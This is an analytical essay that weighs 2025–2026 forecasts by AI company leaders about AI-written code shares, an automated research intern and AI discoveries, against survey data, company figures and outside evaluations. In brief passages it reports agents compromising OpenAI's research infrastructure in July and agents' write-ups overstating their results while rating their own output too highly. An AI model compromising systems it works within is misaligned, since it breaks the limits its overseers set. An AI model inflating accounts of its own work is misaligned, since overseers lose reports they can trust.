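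Heavy users of agents probably produce more code than other people, so AI's share of all code could be well above the average answer. If the 22% of developers above the 80% mark averaged 92%, the rest must have averaged about 34% to bring the overall average to 47%. In that case, AI's share of all code would be 55% if the heavy users produced twice as much code per person as the others, 65% if they produced four times as much, and 77% if they produced ten times as much.

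A reasonable estimate for mid-2026 is therefore that AI writes about 40% to 65% of professional code, not counting code it only assisted with. For late 2025, the evidence supports roughly 25% to 45%. The lower end of that range is close to the 2024 baseline for open-source Python. The upper end is slightly above Sonar's average, to allow for the possibility that heavy users were already producing more than their share of code. Both ranges are judgements, and both surveys may include some code that companies never merged.

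On this evidence, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months was at least 45 percentage points too high if it referred to the whole industry. AI was also not writing essentially all code by March 2026, though he had said only that it "may" be. Dohmke's forecast of 80% by October 2027 could still come true if it covers the whole industry, but Sonar's respondents expected only 65% for that year, even counting AI-assisted code.

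## Company code shares and the forecasts that fell due in 2026

Companies can count their own AI-written code without asking programmers or searching for agents' signatures. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all put the AI-written share of their code at 75% or more for 2026, well above what surveys found for professional programmers in general. All three sell coding tools, and only Anthropic has explained in any detail what its figure leaves out.

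| Date | Company | AI's share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Microsoft | 20–30% | Code in its repositories, or in some projects |
| April 2025 | Google | Over 30% | New code |
| October 2025 | Google | Nearly 50% | New code |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70–90% | Code company-wide, according to a spokesperson |
| February 2026 | Google | About 50% | New code |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code, approved by engineers |
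| April 2026 | OpenAI | Similar to Anthropic's | Code that models "author or co-author" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged lines traced to Claude |

Microsoft's figure comes from a remark by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, on stage at a Meta conference. Crouse (2025), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella*, reports him saying that software wrote perhaps 20–30% of the code "inside of our repos today and some of our projects". The Verge's *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code is now written* has "in some of our projects", which would limit the claim to those projects. Taken literally, both versions count decades of old code as well as new code, which makes the figure hard to believe. If a company had produced code at a steady rate for 20 years and AI had written half of the last two years' output, AI's share of the total would be 5%. Nadella probably meant new code. He also said "written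 by software", which could include files that ordinary programs generate.

Google's figures are easier to compare with one another, but the latest increase is oddly fast. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, put the AI-generated share of code at nearly half in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. Tech4Gamers' *CEO Of Google Announces That AI Now Generates 75%* (2026) reports that the finance chief still gave about 50% on 4 February 2026. Eleven weeks later, Sundar Pichai announced 75%. If the amount of code not generated by AI had stayed constant, Google's total output of new code would have had to double in those weeks.

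The February figure may have been out of date, since Pichai gave 50% as the level for the previous autumn. Google may also have changed what it counts. According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), Pichai described the company's way of working as "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents. When Cognition began counting its agent's edits in June 2025, customers' percentages jumped overnight. A similar change at Google would explain the rise, but there is no direct evidence of one.

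OpenAI's figure is the loosest of the recent ones. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in April 2026 that the company's models were authoring or co-authoring about the same percentage of its code as Claude was at Anthropic. "Co-authoring" could include a change that a person mostly wrote.

Meta set a target for its engineers instead of publishing the share of its code written with AI. Particle's *Meta Accelerates AI Pivot With Training, Coding Targets and New 'Pod' Roles* reports that, for the first half of 2026, Meta wanted 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed. Meta could have met this target with a much lower share than Google's, although Semafor described it as aiming for similar levels. If 65% of engineers barely reached 75%, the rest used no AI, and everyone produced the same amount of code, AI would have helped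 with 49% of the code.

### "Pretty much 100%" at Anthropic

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months. He had submitted 49 pull requests in two days without typing any of the code. For the rest of Anthropic, he put the share at "pretty much 100%". Mike Krieger, who heads Anthropic Labs, put the figure at effectively 100% in February.

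Anthropic's official numbers were lower before and after Krieger spoke. A spokesperson told Nolan in January that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%, and that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. The figure of more than 80% of merged lines came out in early June. Karanjkar's *Anthropic* (2026) dates it to 4 June, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* says it appeared on a Wednesday, which would be 3 June. The Decoder put "over 90" in its headline and "more than 80 percent" in the article.

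The lower figure is the later one, so growth can't explain the conflict. If the share rose steadily from the 50% that Redwood Research estimated for October 2025 to a little over 80% in May, it would have been in the mid-60s when Cherny wrote.

Cherny may have been generalising from the people around him. His team builds a coding agent and uses it all day, so its share of AI-written code should be among the highest in the company. If teams like his produced half of Anthropic's merged lines with a 99% AI share, and the company-wide share was 83%, the AI share of the other half would be 67%. Someone who worked mostly with the first group could easily conclude that almost nobody typed code any more.

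Throwaway code, which Anthropic's leaders included in their estimate of 90% or more, could also account for part of the gap. If Claude wrote 82% of merged lines and 98% of throwaway lines, one throwaway line for every merged line would bring the total to 90%. A total of 98% would require eight throwaway lines for every merged line, even if Claude wrote all the throwaway code.

Another possibility is that people typed very little of the remaining code. Suppose Anthropic traced 82 of every 100 merged lines to Claude, and the other 18 were auto-generated by other programs, written by Claude but not traced, or typed by people. If people typed only two of the 18, Claude wrote about 98% of the lines that were not auto-generated, whether the other 16 were all auto-generated (82/84) or all written by Claude (98/100). Cherny's claim is arithmetically compatible with the official figure, but only if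 hand-typed code had almost disappeared from the company.

Anthropic's own account suggests that its staff were still writing some code in January. Many of them thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026. The June report's prediction that "humans will stop writing code entirely" once the two are equal would be strange if staff had already stopped in January. Cherny and Krieger were probably describing the products they knew best and rounding up. In June, Cherny made a narrower claim, "Claude Code, 100% written by Claude Code" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*).

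### Eight times the code with an 80 percent share

Anthropic's figures for code output and AI code share look inconsistent at first. If output is eight times the old total and AI writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the old total. Engineers would therefore seem to be typing 60% more code than before, although they say they have nearly stopped typing it.

Auto-generated files can resolve this. They count as code not traced to Claude, but no person wrote them, and there were some in the old total too. Let g be their share of all merged lines, and assume that it was the same in 2024 as in 2026. For each line merged in 2024, there are now 8g auto-generated lines, which leaves 1.6 − 8g for people to have written. In 2024 people wrote about 1 − g, ignoring the small amount that Claude wrote then. Hand-written output is therefore

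(1.6 − 8g) / (1 − g)

times its old level.

| Auto-generated share of merged lines | Hand-written output compared with 2024 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.60 times |
| 5% | 1.26 times |
| 10% | 0.89 times |
| 15% | 0.47 times |
| 20% | None |

People type less code than they used to if auto-generated files make up more than about 9% of the code. A share that high seems plausible, since a single file listing the exact version of every package a project uses can run to thousands of lines. Code that Claude wrote but Anthropic failed to trace also lowers the estimate of hand-written code. If it made up another 5% of merged lines, hand-written output in the 10% row would fall from 0.89 to 0.44 times its old level.

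The official share, "more than 80%", is also a minimum. If it were 90%, the code not traced to Claude would be 20% below the old total, even with no auto-generated files. The official figure is therefore best read as a lower bound on Claude's share of the code that Claude or a person wrote. How far the true share exceeds 80% depends on the number of auto-generated and untraced lines, which Anthropic hasn't published.

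One problem with the eightfold figure is that its baseline varies. The introduction to Anthropic's report compares current output with 2021–2025, the body compares it with 2024, and *RSI Is the New AGI* compares it with the first quarter of 2023. Choosing 2023 or 2024 makes little difference because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024, but including 2025 does matter. If output doubled that year, the 2021–2025 average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times 2024 output. The code not traced to Claude would then be 1.9 times 2024 output, which makes the puzzle slightly worse.

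The report also switches between what engineers produce "on average" and what "the typical engineer" produces. The two can differ a great deal when a few people submit more than 20 pull requests a day. If the eightfold rise describes a median engineer, multiplying it by a company-wide share is not strictly valid, because the heaviest users of agents affect the share much more than the median. A smaller problem is that the share is for May, while the output is for the second quarter, which had almost four weeks left when the report appeared.

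Staff estimates of their own output are about half as high. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. The company thinks that estimate was somewhat too high. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, whereas the line count includes everything. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Work like that raises both total output and Claude's share of it, even if people write as much code themselves as before.

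### Scoring "essentially all" in March 2026

The table gives verdicts on five forecasts, with a separate verdict for each reading of Amodei's.

| Forecast | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Company reading, merged lines: not met on time. Industry reading: missed |
| Garman: most developers might not be coding | Mid-2026 | Missed |
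| Zuckerberg: AI writes most of the code for Meta's AI research efforts | April–October 2026 | Cannot be resolved; probably met on share alone |
| Cherny: most of the industry reaches similar shares "in the coming months" | No exact date | Cannot be resolved; had not happened by mid-2026 |
| Scott: AI generates 95% of all code | About 2030 | Not yet due |

Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing "essentially all" code by March 2026, in the same remark as his 90% forecast. "Essentially all" has no agreed threshold, but 95% is a lenient one. Claude probably wrote less than 95% of Anthropic's merged lines in March, since the company claimed only "more than 80%" two months later. The share could have been above 95% with auto-generated and untraced lines excluded, but only if those lines made up most of the code not credited to Claude. The spokesperson's January range of 70–90% also suggests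 that the forecast missed.

The forecast clearly missed for the industry as a whole. The average answer in the JetBrains survey was only 47% two to four months after the due date. Amodei deserves little blame for this because he hedged the forecast with "may".

John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, was more generous. He had put the forecast on his calendar a year earlier, expecting it to look laughable. When the day came, he decided that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had erred mainly by making the change sound too simple.

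Gruber's guess of ten AI-written lines for each human one, a share of 91%, would satisfy the first half of Amodei's remark six months late, with a stretch factor of 2, but not the second half. A share of 99% requires about 100 AI-written lines for each human one, a ratio Gruber expected to take another year or more.

The number of commits on GitHub gives his guess some support. According to Anthropic, GitHub received about one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, roughly 14 times the 2025 rate. If people had kept committing at that rate and AI had made all the extra commits, AI would account for 93% of the total.

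That assumption is generous because ordinary automated programs also make commits, and a commit may contain one line or a thousand. The Next Web puts Claude Code's share of public commits at 4.5%, which is low for such a popular agent if AI is behind nine commits in ten. Missing signatures would explain some of the difference. AI may still have been writing 90% of all code by the middle of the year, if "all code" includes everything that anyone uploads. Even then, "essentially all" would be an exaggeration, and most of that code would never have reached a company's product.

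### Meta's AI research code

In April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta was building a coding agent and an AI research agent to advance Llama, its family of AI models. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months, AI would write "most of the code that's going toward these efforts". People often quote the forecast without its most important restriction, that it covered only the code for these efforts. The interview's title, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, applies the forecast to all of Meta's code.

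By AI writing the code, Zuckerberg meant a system that would receive a goal, run tests, find problems and write better code than "the average very good person on the team". He ruled out autocomplete. The forecast therefore requires AI to write more than 50% of the code and to meet that standard of quality. The window closed at the end of October 2026.

Meta hasn't published the share of its AI research code that AI writes, but figures from elsewhere in the company suggest the first condition was probably met. TechSpot, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that changes to Meta's internal software platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year. If engineers had made as many changes by hand as the year before and AI had made the rest, AI's share of changes would be 69%. Teams building coding agents were probably at least as keen to use them as the engineers who maintain infrastructure.

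The quality condition looks doubtful. The number of new or improved features that reached users rose only 36%, so Meta made more than twice as many changes per feature as a year earlier. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, also reports that major technical and security incidents rose 40% and the time employees spent resolving them rose 70%.

Incidents per change fell by 56% because the number of changes grew much faster than the number of incidents, and incidents per feature were almost unchanged. But each incident took about 21% longer to resolve, possibly because engineers find it harder to repair code they didn't write. The incident figures may cover a different part of the company from the code-change figures, and neither set isolates code that AI wrote. They still count against the idea that agents were already writing better code than very good engineers.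 So does the best model's result on FrontierCode, where it produces a change worth merging only about half the time.

Zuckerberg seems to have been disappointed too. In July 2026 he told employees that agents had not advanced as quickly as expected, according to Küstür's *Mark Zuckerberg AI ajanlarının yavaş ilerlediğini söyledi* (2026). TechSpot reports that a plan to shrink some teams by as much as 60% and rely more on agents lost momentum when the tools didn't deliver the gains executives expected. The forecast about how much code AI would write could still be right, even if the forecaster expected more to come of it.

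Meta's reported productivity gains are much closer to the growth in features than in code. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) reports that output per engineer rose 30% from the start of 2025 to January 2026, and 80% in a year among "power users". Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, attributed most of the 30% to coding agents. According to Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta*, Zuckerberg said on a later earnings call that AI was accelerating software development, but Meta gave no figure for the gain.

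### Developers who no longer code

In mid-2024, when autocomplete was still the main way programmers used AI, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said that in 24 months most developers might not be coding. His forecast is about developers rather than code, so it needs a different measure from the others, because AI could write 90% of the code while every developer still typed some.

The JetBrains survey ran from May to July 2026, almost exactly when Garman's forecast fell due. One in five developers wrote no code without AI, and some of those still typed code with its help. Even if "not coding" only requires agents to write more than 80% of a person's code, about 22% of developers qualified, and the forecast required more than half. Like Amodei, Garman hedged, so the miss is weak evidence about his judgement. He did anticipate a change that had already happened for people like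 Cherny, who told a conference audience in June that he had not written a line of code by hand in about eight months.

In his January post, Cherny expected "most of the industry" to see similar figures in the coming months, though some companies would take longer. "Similar" could mean 100% or the 70–90% that Anthropic's spokesperson gave, but neither was typical of the industry by July. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey of 200 managers at larger American companies that already used AI for software engineering. Two-thirds of them put the share of code that AI had generated or significantly refactored at 51–75%. Most of the answers were below Anthropic's merged-code figure, even though these companies should be ahead of the average and the question counted refactoring.

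In spring 2025, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a longer-term prediction that AI would generate 95% of all code within five years. At that share, AI would write 19 lines for every line from another source. If AI wrote 40% to 65% of professional code in mid-2026, that ratio was between 0.7 and 1.9 and would have to rise 10- to 28-fold by early 2030, doubling every 9 to 13 months.

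Google's ratio rose from 1 to 3 between autumn 2025 and April 2026, if its two figures are comparable, and Anthropic's rose much faster. Scott's forecast therefore requires slower growth than the leading companies have already had. The main risk is that the rest of the industry can't match even that slower pace. Banks, hospitals and the maintainers of old systems have reasons to be wary of code that nobody on their staff wrote. The forecast fails if they and others like them still write more than one line in 20 by hand.

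## The research assistant promised for September 2026

Besides writing code, AI researchers choose questions, design experiments, run them and work out what the results mean. In October 2025 OpenAI set itself a deadline of September 2026 to build an AI assistant that could do some of this work, and on 6 September 2026 it announced that it had succeeded.

### What OpenAI meant by an intern

Sam Altman announced the goal on a livestream. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, appeared with him and described the 2028 system as able to deliver larger research projects on its own. Altman later posted that OpenAI might fail completely, but that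 he thought the public should know about a goal with such large potential effects.

Altman only called the goal plausible, so he deserves little credit or blame for the outcome. Readers can still check whether the assistant arrived, though "intern-level" does not specify a task length, success rate or limit on human help. OpenAI's later descriptions were more specific.

| When | What the assistant would do | Human help |
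|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Work at "intern level" | Not stated |
| Before the due date | Tasks that take a person a few days | None; it works independently |
| September 2026 | "Well-defined research tasks", including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | "Under human direction" |

The middle row comes from a summary of Will Douglas Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, an article based on an interview with Pachocki. The last row is the definition in *Research acceleration* (2026), the report in which OpenAI declared the goal met.

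The bar seems to have dropped between the second description and the third. The evidence for this is limited, because "independently" may be the summary's word and not Pachocki's. "Under human direction" also naturally describes an intern, who normally works on a problem that someone else has chosen. But OpenAI's definition allows for both a supervisor who sets a task and comes back three days later for the result and one who corrects the work every hour.

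Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the result. But the definition mentions a task length, so part of it can be checked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quoted the definition without the task length.

### Agent-workdays, spending and experiments

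Most of the evidence in the September report was about how much OpenAI's researchers used coding agents. In November the company published a second set of figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

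An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. Kahn described the August figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but the figure measures running time, which is an input. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds 24 times as much to the total as one that solves the problem in 20 minutes.

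The spending figures are even harder to interpret. Between August and October, the median researcher's use rose almost fourfold in dollars, but total running time rose only 1.8-fold. If the median researcher's running time grew in line with the total, an hour of agent time cost about twice as much in October as in August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a shift to more expensive models as one reason for the increase.

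OpenAI also reported that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company's computing power had grown over the same period, so researchers could have run more experiments even without better agents. Some of the experiments had little to do with making models more capable. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, tests of safety and security improvements took up most of the computing power used for one class of training experiments for over two weeks.

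The better evidence of an assistant at work comes from technical support at OpenAI. Several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. A capable intern could do this kind of troubleshooting, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text agents produced.

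OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff on how much they valued the agents. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If a team's output is proportional to its size, the remaining 60% with agents would match the whole team without them, which implies a speedup of 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

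The true speedup could easily be smaller. Extra researchers have to share the same computing power, so doubling a team probably doesn't double its output. If output grew only with the square root of headcount, the same answer would imply a speedup of 1.3. The trade was also hypothetical, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### How often the agents finish a task

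The best test of an intern is whether it finishes its assigned work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' requests and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. In September, OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen from January to July, but that over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

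For November, OpenAI updated its method and counted only successes without any intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| A few days | No figure | No figure |

The bottom row matters most because tasks of a few days are the most demanding part of OpenAI's definition. The company does not appear to have published a success rate for them, and the longest tasks it reports results for take up to one working day.

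METR's time-horizon curve gives a rough idea of the missing figure. If tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two bands, a curve through the October figures implies that agents would finish about 17% of 24-hour tasks (three working days) unaided. OpenAI's definition also counts successes with help. If half of the successes on longer tasks involved interventions, the total would be about one in three. Both estimates depend on extending the curve far beyond the data, so they are only illustrations.

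OpenAI acknowledged that the rise since March could partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If agents did only these two kinds of work and never improved at either, their overall success rate would still rise from 25% to 46% if monitoring grew from none of their tasks to 39%.

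A shift that large is unlikely, and the models certainly improved between March and October. But according to OpenAI's September report, monitoring was one of the uses that grew most in 2026, so the change in delegated work probably accounts for some of the rise.

The 25% also shows that a high share of AI-written code is weak evidence that AI can work independently. OpenAI's president had said that AI wrote around four-fifths of the company's code, close to Anthropic's share. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, described the same agents as stumbling on core software engineering. Researchers can have AI write most of their code and still have to step in on three out of four serving tasks.

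The classifier also adds some uncertainty. In September, OpenAI kept only tasks for which it could find a ground truth, such as whether a repaired program ran. This makes the judgements more trustworthy, but AI models do best at tasks with a clear outcome, so the success rate across everything researchers delegated may well be lower.

### Tests by outside researchers

Outsiders have tested AI models on several parts of a researcher's job. The models ranged from better than human experts to almost useless, depending mostly on how much of the problem the testers had already defined.

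The test closest to OpenAI's definition is a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), because a person directed the AI throughout. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used only one task, which had an easily measured goal. Because it compared two AI models, it also doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. Still, such a large improvement between two models from the same year suggests that directed assistance was becoming more useful very quickly.

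Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much less direction. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both.

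Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also answered the questions themselves, which could have made them judge a different approach more harshly. But the split between engineering and research is consistent with OpenAI's account. It also supports the claim to have built an intern, because most people wouldn't expect an intern to produce a conference paper alone.

Epoch AI set an even harder test, InnovationEval. It asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models being tested ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement in score, and Claude Fable 5's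 achieved 2%.

The agents' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better, but they had prior knowledge of the human technique and still didn't fully solve the task. Owen (2026) answers the question in the full report's title with "No". That answer is about automating research as a whole, which is closer to OpenAI's target for March 2028 than to its target for 2026.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, reached a much more favourable result by testing one skill on its own. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so a model couldn't do well just by programming better. The researchers compared the computing power each model needed with that used in the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best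 human attempts.

That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a model would have matched the best experts three or four months before Opus 5.5 came out in September. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI has no research judgement, although OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' judgement in interviews for the November report.

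The results of *TasteVal* and InnovationEval may both be right, because choosing the next experiment on an assigned task is a different skill from finding an original idea. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the two models that scored 15% and 2%, and a gap of a few months matters when performance doubles every three months.

In Epoch AI's other test, six models attempted 11 of its staff's ordinary tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards that Epoch AI expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

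Because the score gives partial credit, a model can score 82% and still fall short of the staff standard on every task, as all the models did. If AI gets eight of the ten things a report needs right, someone still has to find and fix the other two. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

They also rated their own output above better work by people. This is a reason to be cautious about any success rate from an AI judge, including OpenAI's.

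### Whether the intern arrived on time

OpenAI probably met the goal on time by its own definition, though the best evidence for the hardest part comes from METR. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing just before its September announcement, could finish METR tasks that take a person about a week. Those tasks are tidier than ordinary work, but OpenAI's definition requires only "well-defined" ones. Models have also become good at some routine research jobs. Anthropic reported that AI systems reproduced results about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and reached nearly the maximum score fifteen months later.

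OpenAI missed the goal if the intern had to handle a few days of ordinary research work on its own. In October, OpenAI's agents failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours, and longer tasks are presumably harder for them.

Nobody has published a comparison with human interns, who also get stuck and ask for help. An intern might need two weeks for a task that takes a skilled researcher three days, or might never finish it. If interns finished fewer than 35% of such day-long tasks unaided, OpenAI's agents would literally be "intern-level".

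### What it means for Claude to "lead" 26 percent

Anthropic set no public deadline for a research intern, but it has published a measure of how much of its research Claude does. By that measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been below 1% in February.

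The Rundown AI explains that Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one example, Claude found out why a data pipeline had broken, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Anthropic weights each task by human working time. If Claude led ten one-hour tasks and a person led one 30-hour task, Claude's share would be 10/40, or 25%, even though it led ten of the eleven tasks.

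The share can rise faster than Claude's contribution because a task counts only once Claude does most of it. If Claude went from doing 45% of every task to doing 55%, the share would jump from zero to 100%. Claude's contribution varies much more across real tasks, but the threshold probably explains part of the increase from under 1% to 26% in six months. The index also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

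This 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI counts only tasks that researchers handed to agents, while Anthropic counts all of its AI research and development. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their work and agents finished 46% of that half, agents would have done 23% of the total. Anthropic's measure also allows supervision throughout, which OpenAI's November figures exclude.

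Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, but in August it led only 26% of the company's research and development, while people still led the rest.

Gear Live suggested a simpler way to test whether AI was speeding up AI research, by checking if better models arrived faster than before. METR ran a similar test at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

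That is more than the 26% alone could explain. If Claude took over 26% of the work and people did the rest at their old speed, they would finish everything 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Either AI also sped up the work that people still led, or METR overestimated AI's effect. An overestimate is plausible, because the estimate of total acceleration fell as low as 1.1 under some analysis choices and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

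Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

OpenAI's next deadline is March 2028, for an automated AI researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR's results could mean that AI is less than a year from improving itself without people, which would make the 2028 target too late, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. The failures on open-ended questions are a reason to doubt it, because AI that does engineering faster doesn't necessarily come up with good ideas.

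### "Very small discoveries" in 2026

OpenAI made another forecast within days of announcing the research intern, and this one was much too low. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, the company expected AI in 2026 "to be capable of making very small discoveries". It was "pretty confident" of "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond, though it said it could be wrong.

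The 2026 results were not very small. On 26 October, OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Computer scientists had used the conjecture to argue that many other problems were hard. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Fortnow (2026) notes that the proof came with a computer-checked version and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

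Anthropic published its own refutation. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which settled how quickly computers can multiply very large tables of numbers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, made with AI, appeared the same month.

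The forecast for 2026 was therefore met on time, and the one for 2028 was met early. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted less than 12 months after the forecast, when the start of 2028 had been almost 26 months away, so the stretch factor is about 0.45. "In 2028 and beyond" doesn't strictly rule out an earlier date, but nobody who expected results like these in 2026 would have described them as very small.

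Some of the year's AI mathematics contained mistakes. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. People had to check the rest, just as engineers have to review code from agents. But the proofs that settled the forecast had machine-checked versions or had been re-proved by other researchers.

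OpenAI had expected AI to assist with routine research first and make significant discoveries over a year later. Instead, AI models solved famous problems while they were still failing at many one-day research tasks. One likely reason is that a computer can often check whether a proof is correct, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Most research on AI models can't be checked this way, and a plausible but wrong conclusion can go unnoticed for weeks.

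### Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic made a broader forecast in March 2025, in recommendations to the White House. It expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use a computer in all the ways a person can. It would work on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a very capable employee would. It could also control laboratory and factory equipment through a computer.

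The forecast's deadline has not fully passed, since "early 2027" reasonably runs to the end of March. Dario Amodei's own remark that month about AI matching Nobel Prize winners gave a range of two to four years, or March 2027 to March 2029. His company's official forecast was bolder because its date was at or before the start of that range.

The intellectual part of the forecast looks much better than it did a year ago. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, the 2026 proofs meet any reasonable version of the Nobel standard. But "most disciplines" includes biology and engineering, where progress usually depends on experiments and no comparable series of results has appeared. Even in AI research, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not answer the central questions of two ordinary conference submissions, although newer models might do better.

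The comparison with a capable employee is the weakest part of the prediction. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its staff. In August, people still led 74% of research and development at Anthropic, which has perhaps the most practice of any company in handing work to AI.

Provisionally, the forecast looks wrong as worded but right about mathematics. A model released by March could raise the share of work that AI leads, as Claude's rise since February shows. It would be much harder for one model to reach the Nobel standard in most disciplines and do an employee's job for weeks at a time, all within four months.

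## How insiders compare with outside forecasters

People outside the AI companies also made forecasts for these years, some with specific numbers. If outsiders with nothing to sell made the same mistakes as insiders, hype is a weaker explanation for the insiders' predictions.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

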